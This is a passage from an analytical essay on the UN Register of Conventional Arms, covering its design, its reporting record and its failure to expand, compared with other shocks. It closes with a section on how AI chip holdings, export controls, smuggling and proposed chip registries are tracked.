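Reporting could even appeal to governments that wanted to keep trading arms. In the same 1993 article, Laurance argued that the Register "legitimizes the arms trade". A government that reports a sale in effect declares that it does not consider the sale destabilizing, while not reporting it may suggest the opposite.

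A treaty would have given its members grounds to complain when one of them stopped reporting. But it would have bound only the states that joined, and the importers least willing to report would probably have stayed out. Chalmers and Greene thought in 1994 that a formal convention was still premature. The Register relied instead on the political damage of being seen not to take part, which Chalmers and Greene described as "small but real". The damage is probably greater for a government that has already reported once, because people will notice if it stops.

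### Deliveries, numbers and heavy weapons

The Register records deliveries, not orders. Laurance and colleagues attribute this to the belief that one can judge whether an accumulation of arms is excessive and destabilizing only after the fact and in context. Deliveries are also easier to count, since a buyer can cancel an order.

Because the Register counted deliveries and not orders, it left out many deals. For 1992, SIPRI listed 418 deals for weapons in the Register's categories. In 197 of them, the weapons were on order but SIPRI recorded no deliveries that year, so the Register would have missed nearly half of the deals SIPRI knew about even if every country had reported fully.

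The founders chose to record the number of weapons transferred rather than their prices because they were interested in military capability. Prices would also have revealed commercial terms, and the United Nations experts doubted that full disclosure would be widely acceptable. In the resolution, the General Assembly also expressed concern about the effect of arms spending on economic development, but the Register cannot show what a country paid for its weapons.

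If states report only numbers, a new fighter also counts the same as a worn-out one. The panel of experts from 17 countries that met in 1992 under Hendrik Wagenmakers had to decide whether states should name the model. Herbert Wulf, who advised the panel, recalled in an article excerpted by Laurance and colleagues that the panel's views diverged most on this question. The Brazilian and Italian members argued that counting a light, short-range aircraft armed with a machine gun the same way as a modern fighter carrying missiles was the opposite of transparency. Chalmers and Greene report that these members wanted to emphasise how simple their own countries' exports were.

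Many developing countries had been reluctant to have a register at all, but their experts now wanted detailed reports. Several experts from industrialised countries, which had promoted the Register, wanted a simple form, citing national security. The panel compromised by adding two columns for remarks, set slightly apart from the others on the page, and one member said that filling them in was "very voluntary".

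The founders wanted the Register to cover weapons needed for surprise attack. For five of its seven categories, they could draw on definitions that governments had recently negotiated for the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limits the same five types of weapon and defines them in similar wording. A battle tank, for example, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres. The founders then added warships and missiles.

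These categories were less suitable for other parts of the world. Chalmers and Greene observed that Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa had 41 per cent of the world's armed conflicts between 1989 and 1992, but that many states there owned few heavy weapons. An army can attack a poorly armed opponent with civilian vehicles, machine guns and mortars, as recent wars in Chad and Somalia had shown. Some of the boundaries were odd even for wars between well-armed states, since the categories included unarmed armoured vehicles that carry infantry but excluded transport helicopters, which carry them faster.

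The founders also left out spare parts, components and upgrade kits, which can make an old weapon much more effective but are hard to monitor. They excluded smuggled weapons because the illicit trade "defies transparency", as the UN General Assembly put it in a separate resolution on arms transfers.

The panel could adjust the definitions, and its members were still making compromises on the last day of their five weeks of meetings. They made their largest change to the warship category, which originally had a minimum of 850 tonnes. They lowered the minimum to 750 tonnes at the Malaysian member's suggestion and added smaller vessels that can fire missiles or torpedoes at least 25 kilometres. Without that addition, the Register would have missed fast attack craft, which usually displace about 250 tonnes or less and which states trade in larger numbers than bigger warships. The British member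 objected that states would already be reporting the missiles, but most of the panel wanted to count the boats as well.

The missile category became less informative. At China's suggestion, the panel excluded ground-to-air missiles as defensive, although it kept surface-to-air missiles on ships. Britain and the United States insisted that states report missiles and launchers as a single figure. In the panel's example, a country imports 6 launchers, 100 missiles for them and 500 missiles for other launchers, such as aircraft. It reports 606 items, so a reader cannot tell whether it imported 6 launchers or 600.

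### Two reports of the same sale

Laurance and colleagues point out that the word "verification" does not appear in the resolution. Governments that could decline to report would hardly have agreed to let inspectors count their weapons. Wagenmakers added that states might see an independent body as discriminatory, so he preferred to let governments question each other. The panel expected UN staff to file and distribute the returns but not to check them. The UN estimated that it needed three more posts for this, at about $228,000 a year.

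In place of inspection, the Register asks both sides of a sale to report it. Suppose that an exporter reports sending 40 tanks to a neighbouring country. The outcome depends on what the importer does:

- It reports 40 tanks from the same exporter. The two returns confirm each other.
- It reports 30, or sends a nil return. At least one return is wrong, or the two governments are using different definitions or dates.
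- It does not report. The 40 tanks still appear in the Register, but only on the exporter's word.

Exporters and importers are both asked to report their transfers, which gives a hesitant government a reason to report honestly, because it cannot be sure that its trading partner will leave the transfer out. Other governments can also raise a discrepancy with either side. According to Wagenmakers, UN rules did not allow information from non-governmental sources into official debates, so a mismatch between two official returns would be easier to raise there than a contradiction between a return and SIPRI's figures.

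The check does not work if both governments leave out a sale they want to hide. It also depends on wide participation, and in the first year only 51 of 192 recorded transfers matched.

### Title, control and timing

The exporter's and importer's returns can match only if both governments agree on what counts as a transfer and when it happens. The panel largely settled what counts by requiring that title and control pass to another state. Under the annex alone, the test would have been whether the arms crossed a border.

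This rule covers cases where location alone would be misleading. A country that stores its tanks on an ally's territory has not transferred them, but if it later gives them to the ally, that is a transfer even though the tanks have not moved. Likewise, a government that buys artillery from a country hosting its troops has imported the guns, even if they stay in that country.

The panel could not agree on when a transfer takes effect, so governments were to follow their own criteria and were invited to explain them. If 40 tanks leave the exporter's factory in December 1992 and the importer's army accepts them in February 1993, the exporter may list them for 1992 and the importer for 1993. Their returns then disagree in both years, although both governments have reported honestly. An outsider can often resolve the mismatch by comparing the two years' returns, unless the same countries trade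 similar weapons every year.

The form helps trace weapons that pass through several countries, because exporters and importers can name the state of origin, if it is not the exporter, and any intermediate location.

### Why stockpiles stayed out

A transfer involves at least two states, whereas a government's stockpiles and arms production usually involve only one. The United Nations experts noted the same difference between arms transfers and military spending. A government that reports its imports often reveals only what its supplier, and perhaps SIPRI, already knows, while reporting its holdings may tell its rivals something new.

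Chalmers and Greene wrote that the public figures for many large developing countries' stocks had wide margins of error. Later declarations showed that even NATO's estimates of Soviet and East European arsenals, based on a huge intelligence effort during the Cold War, were not always very accurate. Accurate figures might also embarrass some states. A government with thousands of obsolete tanks would give its critics a number that made its army look stronger than it was.

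Stocks also take more work to count. Chalmers and Greene estimated that a state's holdings could be 30 to 40 times what it buys in a year, and that states do not always keep accurate records of older weapons. Governments would first have to agree on which weapons belong in the total. The 1992 panel listed questions it thought they needed to answer:

- Do the weapons of coastguards, reserves and paramilitary forces count?
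- Do weapons in storage count, or those waiting to be scrapped?
- Is a tank that a country assembles from foreign parts an import or national production?
- Should states report production by number or by value, and when they order the weapons or when they receive them?

The answers could change the totals considerably. Russia's border troops reportedly had 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 90 heavy artillery pieces, more than some countries' armies. But the European treaty had already settled several of these questions. Under that treaty, weapons in storage count towards a country's overall limit, while museum pieces do not.

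These difficulties were a better reason to delay including stockpiles than to leave them out permanently, and many governments expected only a delay. Chalmers and Greene say that the wide agreement of 1991 rested partly on an understanding that the Register would expand to holdings and national production. The resolution partly supports them. In paragraph 10, the Assembly invited background information "pending the expansion of the Register", as if expansion were certain. In paragraph 11, however, it committed itself only to keeping the scope under review, with a group of experts to report in 1994. Ian Anthony therefore went too far when he wrote, in his preface to the report by Laurance and colleagues, that the resolution "requires" expansion.

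### What annual transfers cannot show

The number of weapons a country has at the end of a year follows from a simple sum:

*closing holdings = opening holdings + imports + national production − exports − losses*

Losses include weapons destroyed in war, wrecked in accidents or scrapped. Exports here mean weapons that leave the country's own forces. The Register counts imports and exports, which are only two of the five quantities needed to work out the total.

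Take two imaginary countries that each import 50 tanks in a year and export none.

| Tanks | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening holdings | 200 | 3,000 |
| Imports | +50 | +50 |
| National production | 0 | +400 |
| Exports | 0 | 0 |
| Losses | −10 | −150 |
| Closing holdings | 240 | 3,300 |
| Imports shown in the Register | 50 | 50 |

Both countries have reported truthfully and completely, and their returns are identical, although Country B ends the year with almost fourteen times as many tanks. Country B has also added 300 tanks to its forces, while Country A has added 40.

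Adding up the returns over a longer period does not solve the problem. If the same figures recur for ten years, each country will have reported 500 imported tanks, but Country A will own 600 tanks and Country B 6,000. A reader who knew the opening holdings from another source could estimate Country A's total fairly well, because it builds nothing and loses little. The reader would miss the 4,000 tanks Country B built and the 1,500 it lost.

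Imports can even rise while an arsenal shrinks. If a country imports 50 modern tanks and scraps 200 old ones, its holdings fall by 150, but the Register shows only the imports. Something similar could happen in Greece and Turkey, which received surplus weapons from their NATO allies under the European treaty. According to Laurance and colleagues, the recipients had agreed to destroy older equipment in return. Their imports therefore exaggerated the growth of their forces.

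Export figures also don't show whether the exporter's own arsenal shrank. A country that sells 100 tanks from its army's stores has 100 fewer, while one that sells 100 new tanks from the factory has as many as before, and the standard form records both sales the same way. Many of Germany's exports in 1992 were surplus weapons from the former East German army, but a reader could learn this only from the optional remarks.

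Full figures on holdings and production would remove most of this uncertainty and provide a check that does not depend on a trading partner. Chalmers and Greene pointed out that a reader could then calculate how many weapons a country must have withdrawn from service. If Country B declares 3,000 tanks in January and 3,300 in December, and has imported 50 and built 400, it must have lost or scrapped 150. They also suggested asking governments to report withdrawals separately. If Country B reported only 20, its neighbours would know that at least one of its figures was wrong.

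## How long did the opportunity last, and why did other shocks achieve less?

The Assembly founded the Register in December 1991 with no votes against, but it might have refused six months later. In his article for the Arms Control Association, Laurance recalled that by June 1992 most of the panel working out the reporting procedures thought the resolution would no longer pass.

He published this recollection nineteen years afterwards, and nobody tested the panel's opinion. The Assembly did endorse the register's procedures in December 1992, but approving rules for an existing register is easier than founding one. If the panel was right, the opportunity ended less than a year and a half after the fighting in Kuwait stopped.

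The opportunity closed partly for commercial reasons. As the Cold War ended, governments bought fewer weapons for their own forces, and Laurance and colleagues report that arms manufacturers pressed them not to restrict exports as well. The suppliers' talks had also stalled by then.

### The first returns

Most governments missed the April 1993 deadline for reporting their 1992 arms transfers. Of the 186 governments the UN had asked, 78 had replied by late September, according to Laurance and colleagues. Chalmers and Greene counted 80 replies in the UN's first annual report that October, and three more afterwards.

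These totals slightly overstate participation, because at least seven of the 80 governments had not filled in the form. Nigeria explained that a fire had destroyed its records, and South Africa thought it inappropriate to report while under a UN arms embargo. Chalmers and Greene thought the UN had counted such replies because it understandably wanted a high figure in the first year.

Nearly all the large exporters reported. Chalmers and Greene write that SIPRI's top fourteen all did so, but SIPRI's ranking for 1992 puts North Korea, which did not report, in ninth place. Among importers, all of the leading fifteen in the industrialised world reported, but only eight of the leading fifteen in the developing world did. Saudi Arabia, Iran, Syria and Kuwait were among those missing, so the Register had the least first-hand information about the region whose war had prompted it.

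Exporters' reports filled part of the gap. Brazil reported sending 50,328 artillery rockets to Saudi Arabia, about three-quarters of all the missiles and launchers in that year's Register.

Laurance and colleagues found 51 matches among the year's 192 transfers, or 27 per cent. They counted fairly generously, accepting differences of up to 15 per cent. For example, they counted a match when France reported sending 26 guns to Singapore and Singapore reported receiving 24, but not when the United States reported sending 492 tanks to Greece and Greece reported 347.

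Their other figures do not quite add up. The report's summary lists 51 matches, 17 conflicts and 126 transfers that nobody could check, which makes 194. A later table splits the unchecked transfers into 73 that the other government left out of its return and 51 where the other government sent no return, which brings the total to the correct 192. But the accompanying text gives 67 for the first of these groups and 16 for the conflicts. The number of matches is 51 throughout. The authors found no evidence that any government had cheated.

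When Chalmers and Greene examined the returns filed in 1997, they left out transfers to countries that had not reported, since those could never match. Exporters had listed 152 transfers, 96 of them to countries that had also reported, and 40 of those 96 matched, or 42 per cent. SIPRI's figure of 27 per cent for 1992 is not directly comparable, because it included transfers to non-reporting countries. Counting all 152 transfers in the 1997 returns would lower their share to 26 per cent, while leaving out the non-reporting countries in 1992 would raise that year's share to about 36 per cent. The two methods still differ in other ways, but these figures suggest that governments' reports matched only a little more often than before, if at all.

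### The failure to expand

Those who objected in 1991 had accepted a register of transfers partly because the General Assembly promised a review in 1994. Experts from 23 governments carried out the review, and Chalmers and Greene describe them as in effect a negotiating group for the Assembly. The main question was whether to ask all states to report their arms holdings and national production.

They had some voluntary reports to work from. Twenty-four countries had included figures on their holdings in their first returns, and fifteen of these had also reported national production. Most belonged to the European security conference, whose members already exchanged such information in confidence. The figures also showed how much a common form would have to standardize. Britain declared 23,892 missiles and launchers and the United States 43,975, while Germany declared 40 because it left out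 its classified stocks.

The experts could not agree to add either holdings or production. Many had worried that they were meeting a year too early, with little experience of the Register. The next group, in 1997, had more experience but still failed to agree even on smaller changes, such as lowering the minimum calibre for artillery from 100 to 75 millimetres, though it came close. Chalmers and Greene report that Egypt would not accept these changes unless the Register also covered weapons of mass destruction, while South Africa and others demanded that it include light weapons. The group again left reporting on holdings and production optional, but agreed that the UN should publish whatever states volunteered.

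Egypt had already stopped reporting. According to the *Conventional Arms Report* (1996), Egypt announced in autumn 1994 that it would no longer take part because the Register had not expanded. The Register lost one of its few Arab participants because the review failed.

In a United Nations report in 2000, the Secretary-General was still encouraging states to volunteer figures on holdings and production. Laurance found that only 23 states voluntarily reported holdings in 2009, one fewer than in the first year. Nineteen of them were European, and he considered these states the least likely to fight each other with heavy weapons.

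Reporting on transfers held up better. Chalmers and Greene count 82 participants in 1993 and 92 in 1996, even though governments could not agree on anything more ambitious. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2026) received 75 returns in 2025 and 71 in 2024. Its yearbook had put the 2024 figure at 65, perhaps before late returns arrived. When UNODA requested the returns due in May 2026, reporting on holdings and national production was still voluntary. UNODA estimates that the Register covers about 90 per cent of the global arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently.

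Some of the interest faded because wars like the one over Kuwait became rare. Most later conflicts took place inside states, and the fighters mainly used small arms, which the original Register left out. *The Inadequacies of the UN Arms Register*, a 2012 essay from the Indian defence institute IDSA, blames this mismatch for a fall in reporting. It also claims that the Register was essentially an attempt to stem Russian arms exports, which is hard to believe because the Soviet Union co-sponsored the Register.

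### What made 1991 different?

Six conditions may have helped the war over Kuwait lead to a register. Governments traced the harm to Iraq's arms build-up, and the countries that had supplied the weapons were embarrassed. Iraq had few defenders. The great powers were cooperating, and the UN was already preparing a proposal that would require little of any country.

The G7 leaders blamed Iraq's arms imports for its invasion of Kuwait, and that belief was enough to put arms transfers on the agenda, even though the imports do not explain the invasion very well.

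Embarrassment explains Britain's sudden change of policy better than it explains other states' behaviour. Japan promoted the Register just as early, although its own policy barred nearly all arms exports. The Soviet Union also supported the Register, despite facing little public criticism at home.

Iraq's isolation made it easier for states to vote for the Register, even Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which had abstained in 1988. But neither country submitted a report for 1992, so hostility to Iraq did not make them more willing to publish their own arms imports.

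The great powers had begun to cooperate before the war, since the Soviet Union had already voted for the study. The register did not need their full cooperation. China took no part in the final vote and later left the suppliers' talks because of a dispute over Taiwan, but it still reported its transfers for 1992.

Preparation before the war probably mattered a good deal. The experts finished their study in July 1991, two and a half years after the Assembly had asked for it. If the Assembly had commissioned the study only after the war, in December 1991, the same pace would have produced a report in mid-1994. By then governments were failing to agree even on expanding the register they already had. The experts might have worked faster with a war fresh in their minds, but they would have needed to work much faster to finish before then.

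The best-supported explanation for the register's adoption is that states had to do little to take part, because a more demanding proposal failed under similar conditions. The suppliers' talks also grew out of the war, when Iraq was isolated and the states that had armed it were embarrassed, and the great powers were cooperating closely enough to hold them. The talks failed over advance notice of sales, while the Assembly adopted a register based on voluntary reports afterwards.

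A modest request is not enough by itself. In 1976 Japan asked only for a study, and the First Committee still shut down the debate.

A voluntary request does not necessarily produce fewer reports than a legal duty. The Arms Trade Treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 2013, obliges its members to report their arms exports and imports every year. Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, found that 72 of the 113 states due to report on 2024, or 64 per cent, had done so by early October 2025. In the same year, 75 states reported to the Register, about 39 per cent of UN members. The treaty's rate is higher, but it binds only states that chose to join, and the United States, Russia and India have not. Reporting among its members has also declined, since 87 per cent of the reports due for 2015 eventually arrived. The treaty also lets governments leave out sensitive information.

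### Three other shocks

The table compares the war over Kuwait with three other events that might have led governments to share more information with each other. Only the one in Libya clearly achieved less. The other two led to binding rules, though in one case this took much longer.

| | Kuwait, 1990–91 | Libya, 2011 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Iraq's nuclear programme, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm traced to a build-up | Yes | Partly | No, to an accident and official silence | A build-up, but no bomb |
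| Embarrassed suppliers | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Yes |
| Isolated offender | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Great powers cooperating | Mostly | Briefly | On this subject | Mostly |
| Proposal in preparation | Yes | Yes, a treaty on the arms trade | Yes | Very little |
| Cheap request | Yes | No new request | Fairly | No |
| Result | Voluntary register, nine months after the war | No new general rule clearly due to the shock | Binding convention in five months | Model for binding agreements in six years |

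Four cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, especially when two come from the same country and the same war. Several entries are also matters of judgement, and knowing that the great powers later agreed on something could bias the judgement that they were cooperating. The selection leaves out most shocks that led to nothing. The Iran-Iraq War killed far more people than the war over Kuwait, and suppliers in many countries armed both sides, but governments did not respond by agreeing to report their sales. The comparisons can suggest explanations and cast doubt on simple ones, but they can't show that any condition was necessary.

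### Libya, 2011

In February 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces began killing Libyans who had risen against his government. Several European countries had sold him weapons since 2003, when he renounced weapons of mass destruction and Western governments began to accept him as a customer. The press asked who had armed him, much as it had about Saddam Hussein. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo within two weeks.

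Laurance, writing for the Arms Control Association that year, asked why the reaction went no further. In 1991, he argued, the Cold War system of arming allies had collapsed and governments had not yet replaced it. By 2011 most exporters judged sales by published criteria and were comfortable doing so. British critics therefore accused their government of breaking its own rules, and mainly wanted it to apply them better. Governments could deal with the embarrassment over Libya within existing arrangements, whereas the embarrassment over Iraq had helped to create new ones.

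The harm was also different because Gaddafi was attacking people in his own country, which did not require a huge arsenal. Libya's neighbours had less reason to feel threatened than Saudi Arabia had in 1990. An annual list of tank deliveries would therefore have seemed an odd response.

Governments had been working towards the Arms Trade Treaty since 2006, so the Assembly's adoption of it two years after the Libyan uprising is weak evidence that Libya achieved more than Laurance thought. Experts he spoke to at UN meetings in March 2011 told him that Libya had not influenced the negotiators. The uprising had begun only weeks earlier, so it may have had an effect later. Still, the case suggests that a shock can appear to have achieved more than it did when a proposal was already under way.

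The same doubt applies to the Register, because its experts were already at work when Iraq invaded and might have recommended something without a war. But their first chairman had doubted in 1990 that a general register was feasible, so the war's influence is easier to see than Libya's.

### Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the accident, governments meeting in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force in October 1986.

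The convention requires a state to immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected of any accident whose radiation could matter to another country's safety. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident. This is a legal duty, unlike reporting to the Register.

The preparation resembled that of 1991. The IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in January 1985, and government experts turned the idea into a draft treaty in four weeks in the summer of 1986. This time the offender, the Soviet Union, was itself a great power, so the offender's isolation cannot explain the result. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had himself called for an early-warning system in May.

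Governments probably accepted a binding rule because each could easily imagine being downwind. Laurance similarly thinks exporters were able to agree on restraint for shoulder-fired missiles, which can bring down airliners, because all states could suffer if terrorists got hold of them. By contrast, a state that buys tanks usually expects them to make it safer.

The duty to report was also light in practice. A government with no serious accident has nothing to report, and after an accident its neighbours may detect the radiation anyway. The negotiators made notification voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, so the most secret activities stayed outside the obligation, as arms holdings did in the Register. Each state also judges for itself whether a release is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low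 to be dangerous there. The evidence pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied there had been an accident and no government reported one.

### Iraq's secret nuclear programme

The war that led to the Register also exposed a failure of nuclear inspection. Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and had accepted regular visits by the IAEA. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and in 1991 they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at a site the agency had been visiting for years. Its inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared and had little power to look for anything else.

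In 1993 the IAEA's board endorsed a voluntary scheme for reporting nuclear imports and exports, similar to the Register. In May 1997 it approved the far more intrusive Model Additional Protocol, a text that each country can turn into a binding agreement with the agency. A government that accepts it must declare much more of its nuclear research, manufacturing and trade, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

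This took six years, and the Register's opportunity had closed long before then. The IAEA had permanent staff who could keep working on the problem and existing inspection agreements to build on. It also received a second warning in 1992, when its inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements.

The protocol covers what a country has and makes at home, which the Register's founders could not persuade governments to report. Most countries had already promised not to build nuclear weapons, so a hidden enrichment plant was evidence of a broken promise, but they had made no such promise about tanks. As Chalmers and Greene explain, the Register does not presume that the arms trade is illegitimate. Governments could therefore ask for reports on tanks, but they had no agreed rule to justify searching for them.

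Even so, the protocol drew an objection familiar from the First Committee. Its heaviest duties fall on countries without nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers choose how much of it to accept. Egypt has refused to sign a protocol while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

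## What do states report today about their AI chips?

No state has an international duty to report AI chips, the processors built for training and running large AI models, although most have a legal duty to declare their nuclear material. The Register has no category for AI chips, and no government appears to declare its national total to any international body. Researchers have to estimate the totals from chipmakers' accounts, customs records and press reports, much as SIPRI did with arms deals before 1992.

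The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group. Because some chips are many times more powerful than others, it converts chip counts into "H100-equivalents", named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. According to *AI Chip Owners*, the group divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. For example, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

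### Where the chips are and who owns them

The world probably had around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million in January. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on smuggling, implies about 22 million, since it describes 660,000 as roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock. Both figures are already out of date, because total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

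Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including chips that China makes itself), and the remaining 18 per cent elsewhere. Researchers worked out these shares from customs records in October 2026. So few AI chips existed before 2022 that deliveries since then come close to the total stock, whereas four years of tank deliveries would be a poor measure of an army's size.

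The figures for China are the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. Smuggling may have added between 290,000 and 1.6 million, so China's total could be between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's separate data on large computing clusters and also treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

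Most AI chips belong to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most. The ranges around these estimates are widest where Epoch has little evidence of how a chipmaker's output was divided among its customers. It cannot name the owners of a significant minority of chips.

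Knowing who owns a chip does not settle which country it should count towards. Suppose an American company owns 20,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese developer. Epoch's ownership data would list the chips under the American company, customs records would place them in Malaysia, and a Chinese company would be using the computing power. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found similar differences across the industry. It linked Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but found only one of these activities on Swiss territory. It adds that neither kind of link proves government control.

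### What governments already know

Governments hold a good deal of relevant information, but they collected most of it for other purposes.

| Record | What it shows | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Buyer, destination and type of chip, where a sale needs a licence | Mainly the exporting government |
| Customs records | Value of shipments between countries, under broad product codes | The public, and the UN if the country reports |
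| Company accounts | Income from chip sales, spending on data centres | The public, though usually without numbers of chips |
| AI and data-centre laws | Computing power used to train a model, or a site's electricity use | Regulators, who publish some of it |

The United States came closest to a record of national holdings. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any very large computing cluster they acquired, including its location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reports. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, but this doesn't show how many chips exist. The EU also collects data on electricity use from larger data centres, but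 the figures do not separate AI chips from other computers.

The main information that states already share about AI chips is their customs records, which the UN publishes in a database called Comtrade. World Trade Atlas warns that the product codes cover all chips, computers and parts, not just AI chips. The League of Nations' arms yearbook had much the same weakness. Coverage is also patchy, even for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. GTAIC's *GPU Market December 2024* (2024) had to use trading partners' figures for Taiwan and Vietnam because they report to Comtrade rarely or not at all.

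Licences contain more detail. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing sales of some powerful Nvidia and AMD chips to China case by case. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), an exporter must show that its shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. The exporter must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, and have an independent laboratory test every shipment. But American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so the importing country's government may never see this information.

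CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that he had asked the United States which companies were importing the chips. The US government wanted Malaysia to stop the chips from going on to China, but "we don't even know who are importing these chips", he said. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, and if its government cannot identify the importers, it could not report its AI chips even if it wanted to.

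### The American rule of November 2026

Until recently, American export law did not cover most remote use of chips. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, decided that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that, as a result, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip without a licence could still remotely use one in another country.

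A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

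The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several linked data centres. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

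The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the United States sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see.

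To comply with the rule, data centres have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. This could give the US government a fairly good picture of Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, which a count of hardware would not show. The rule does not require anyone to share this information with other governments.

Congress has considered bills that would go further. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of chips under export control law, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require exporters to tell the Bureau if they learned that chips had ended up in the wrong place. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give congressional committees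 advance notice of chip sales to China, as they already receive for large arms sales.

### Smuggled chips

Official records also miss chips that reach China illegally. Epoch AI compiled alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and press investigations. The table shows some of them.

| Company or staff involved | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
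| Megaspeed | About 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| All cases listed, including others | About 157,000 | About 282,000 |

Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that was redirecting it to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of the equipment to China, though Epoch thinks other passages imply that at least half of it went there.

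Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Import records alone would not have revealed this gap. In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist over suspected diversion to China.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It first scaled up the known cases to allow for undetected ones, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced the median of 660,000. The first method depends heavily on a guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade. The main text gives a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent for that share,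 but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent.

Trade statistics offer a separate check, like the Register's comparison of exporters' and importers' returns. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, since customs figures can also differ for innocent reasons.

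Even openly held chips can be hard to assign to a country. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Hong Kong has its own customs service. An exporter could therefore list the chips as delivered to China while the mainland had no record of importing them.

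### Proposals for a registry

The idea of a chip registry predates most of these cases. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper on verifying limits on AI training. Inspectors would use the directory to choose which chips to examine for traces of forbidden training runs. Later that year Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that the US government keep a registry of exported chips and inspect a random sample to see whether the owners still had them.

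The best-known proposal for an international AI chip registry appeared in February 2024 in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and each chip would have a unique identifier. Like the UN Register, it would record transfers, but it would follow each chip from the factory and include sales within a country, so adding up the entries would show how many chips each country and company held. Only chips made before the registry began, and those lost or scrapped without a report, would distort the totals.

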